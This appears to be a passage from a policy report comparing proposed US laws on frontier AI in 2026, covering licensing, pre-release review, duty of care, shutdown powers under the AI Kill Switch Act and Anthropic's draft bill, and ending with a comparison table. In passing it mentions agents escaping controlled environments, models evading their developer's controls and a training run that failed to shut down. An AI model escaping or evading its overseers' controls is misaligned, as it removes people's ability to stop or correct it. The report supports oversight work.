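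The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* criticizes the bill for leaving out whistleblower protection. The June draft had a section against retaliation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026), which the commentary considered the best-designed part. Without such protection, an employee who reports a danger may lose her job. The omission is serious because the law relies on reports, and the people most likely to notice an unmonitored test are employees of the company that failed to monitor it.

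The bill would also displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the June draft would, according to the sponsors' summary. Supporters of a single federal standard, such as Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, argue that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete. The commentary calls removing working state laws "a bold bet" when the federal replacement might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the ban on state rules in place, large developers could have fewer obligations than they do today.

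Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Under the new version, federal law would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could probably keep its annual audits. Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The bill would then apply to internal deployment, which a license for public release would not cover. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

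### Waiting, evaluation and a duty of care

A Senate bill would give the government access to a model for 45 days before its release. The requirement is triggered by the planned release, so internal use could begin earlier. This report does not count a waiting period as a license if the developer may release the model when the period ends, whatever officials have found. Officials could still use the time to warn the operators of power stations and banks about a new hacking ability, or to persuade the developer to delay.

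If a developer updated its model every three weeks and every update needed its own 45 days, each version would be at least two versions out of date by the time customers got it. The bill would therefore need a rule for minor changes, like the change plans for medical devices. A developer could also object that the government would see its unreleased product for six weeks, so the security of the government's systems would matter.

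Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, from September 2025, comes closer to a license. A developer of an advanced system would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program and provide information about the system's training and design when asked. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Since that requirement doesn't include passing the evaluation, a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly.

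The minimum fine is small compared with the developer's other costs. Renting 100,000 chips costs $1 million in about five hours. A developer might pay the minimum for a month if it expected to earn more by releasing first, so the prohibition on deployment would also have to be enforceable by court order.

Senate negotiators have been considering a duty of care and a power to block models. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm, and courts usually apply it afterward, when a victim sues. It can cover dangers that no legislature has listed and become stricter as good practice improves. Its weakness is that the developer first decides what is reasonable and may be wrong, whereas the power to block would let the government act before the harm occurs.

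Much depends on what the government would have to prove to block a model. If it had to show that the developer had been careless, a careful company could still release a very dangerous model. If it had to show only that the model was dangerous, the duty of care would add little to the power to block. A sensible combination might let the government block a dangerous model even if the developer had been careful, but make the developer pay damages only if it had been careless.

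### Power to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from Representative Ted Lieu and others, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would not require a license beforehand. The department would set a standard for shutdown capability, and a graduated framework for correcting deployments would mean officials don't have to start with the most drastic order.

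The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. This is a useful compromise between a fixed threshold and the broad discretion in the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers would know when to expect a change, although AI can change a lot in a year.

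A shutdown standard addresses a failure that a release license misses. OpenAI expected its September 20 training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Requiring the company to demonstrate the shutdown in advance might have exposed the problem. However, a shutdown order does little once a model's weights are published, and like any power used after the fact, it depends on officials learning about the danger in time.

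Anthropic's draft bill would give a judge the power to stop a model. It would also require developers to test frontier models, disclose the results and accept periodic visits from independent evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its evaluation to tell the Commerce Department, according to *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, the Iranian agency Mehr News' summary of reporting by Reuters and Politico.

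The Commerce Department could then ask the judge to halt the model's release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that biological weapons, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. The draft expressly denies every agency and official the power to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on their own authority.

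Anthropic has an interest in this last rule because in June the Commerce Secretary forced two of its models off the market with a letter, and the draft would have required him to persuade a judge first. That does not make the proposal wrong. A hearing would have made the government produce its evidence about Fable 5 and let Anthropic try to show that other models could find the same flaws. The rule would also better protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them for their opinions.

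The standard of proof is harder to defend. Testers may find that a model can attack the software in power stations but be unable to show that any particular attack is imminent. Under a licensing law, that finding could be enough to refuse a release until the developer had better safeguards, whereas Anthropic's draft might require the government to wait until someone was preparing the attack. A court order also takes time. The Hugging Face break-in took about two days, less than the 72 hours an evaluator would have just to file its report.

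The threshold of 50 casualties has also drawn criticism. Futurism, the news site that published Wilkins, accused Anthropic in a headline of secretly lobbying for it. Any such number will look callous, but without one a judge might have to consider halting a model over a single accident. A lower threshold for a short suspension and a higher one for a permanent ban would avoid most of this problem. Judges already work this way when they grant a temporary order on limited evidence and hold a full hearing soon afterward.

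### Congress in December 2026

The Sanders-Casar bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) was still in committee after the election. All pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities make hearings much more likely. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day one". It is unclear how many of her colleagues agree, and Landes doubts that Democrats will unite behind a bill with 20-year prison terms.

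Even if united, the 56 Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, counting the seats Democrats had secured by December 1. A bill with permits seems unlikely to attract that many while Trump remains popular with Republican voters. Reporting duties have a better chance because they began as a bipartisan proposal, though Trahan risks losing Obernolte's support by making them stricter.

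The parties show some signs of agreement. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills after agents escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of AI incidents for Congress. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but its proposals as reported do not include a license.

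Committee politics could slow all of these proposals. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI and then lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A bill that creates a department, licenses companies and changes criminal law would go to several committees, any of which could hold it up, while fewer committees could hold up a reporting bill.

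| Proposal | Object licensed | Test | Stopping power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Company or model; the text is ambiguous | Programs for managing risk, testing and reporting incidents | An oversight body can refuse a license |
| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Training and deployment | Safety of high-concern systems | A new agency can refuse a permit or use emergency powers |
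| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Data center, training run and major improvements | Computing thresholds and banned abilities | A national regulator can refuse any of three licenses |
| National AI Charter Act, 2026 | Company | Charter terms on governance, safety and competition | Congress or a new authority can refuse a charter |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Development and deployment | Rules that a new department would write | The department can refuse approval or disable a system; superintelligence is illegal |
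| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | None | Disclosure and incident reports | No duty to wait for consent |
| S. 2938, 2025 | None | Cooperation with a federal evaluation | A developer that does not cooperate cannot deploy |
| Senate bill for early access | None | Government examination of the model | Release waits 45 days |
| Senate negotiators' plan | None | Reasonable care | The government can block models |
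| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | None | Capability for catastrophic harm; ability to shut down | Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | None | Developer tests and independent evaluations | A judge can halt a model if the Commerce Department proves imminent, large-scale harm |
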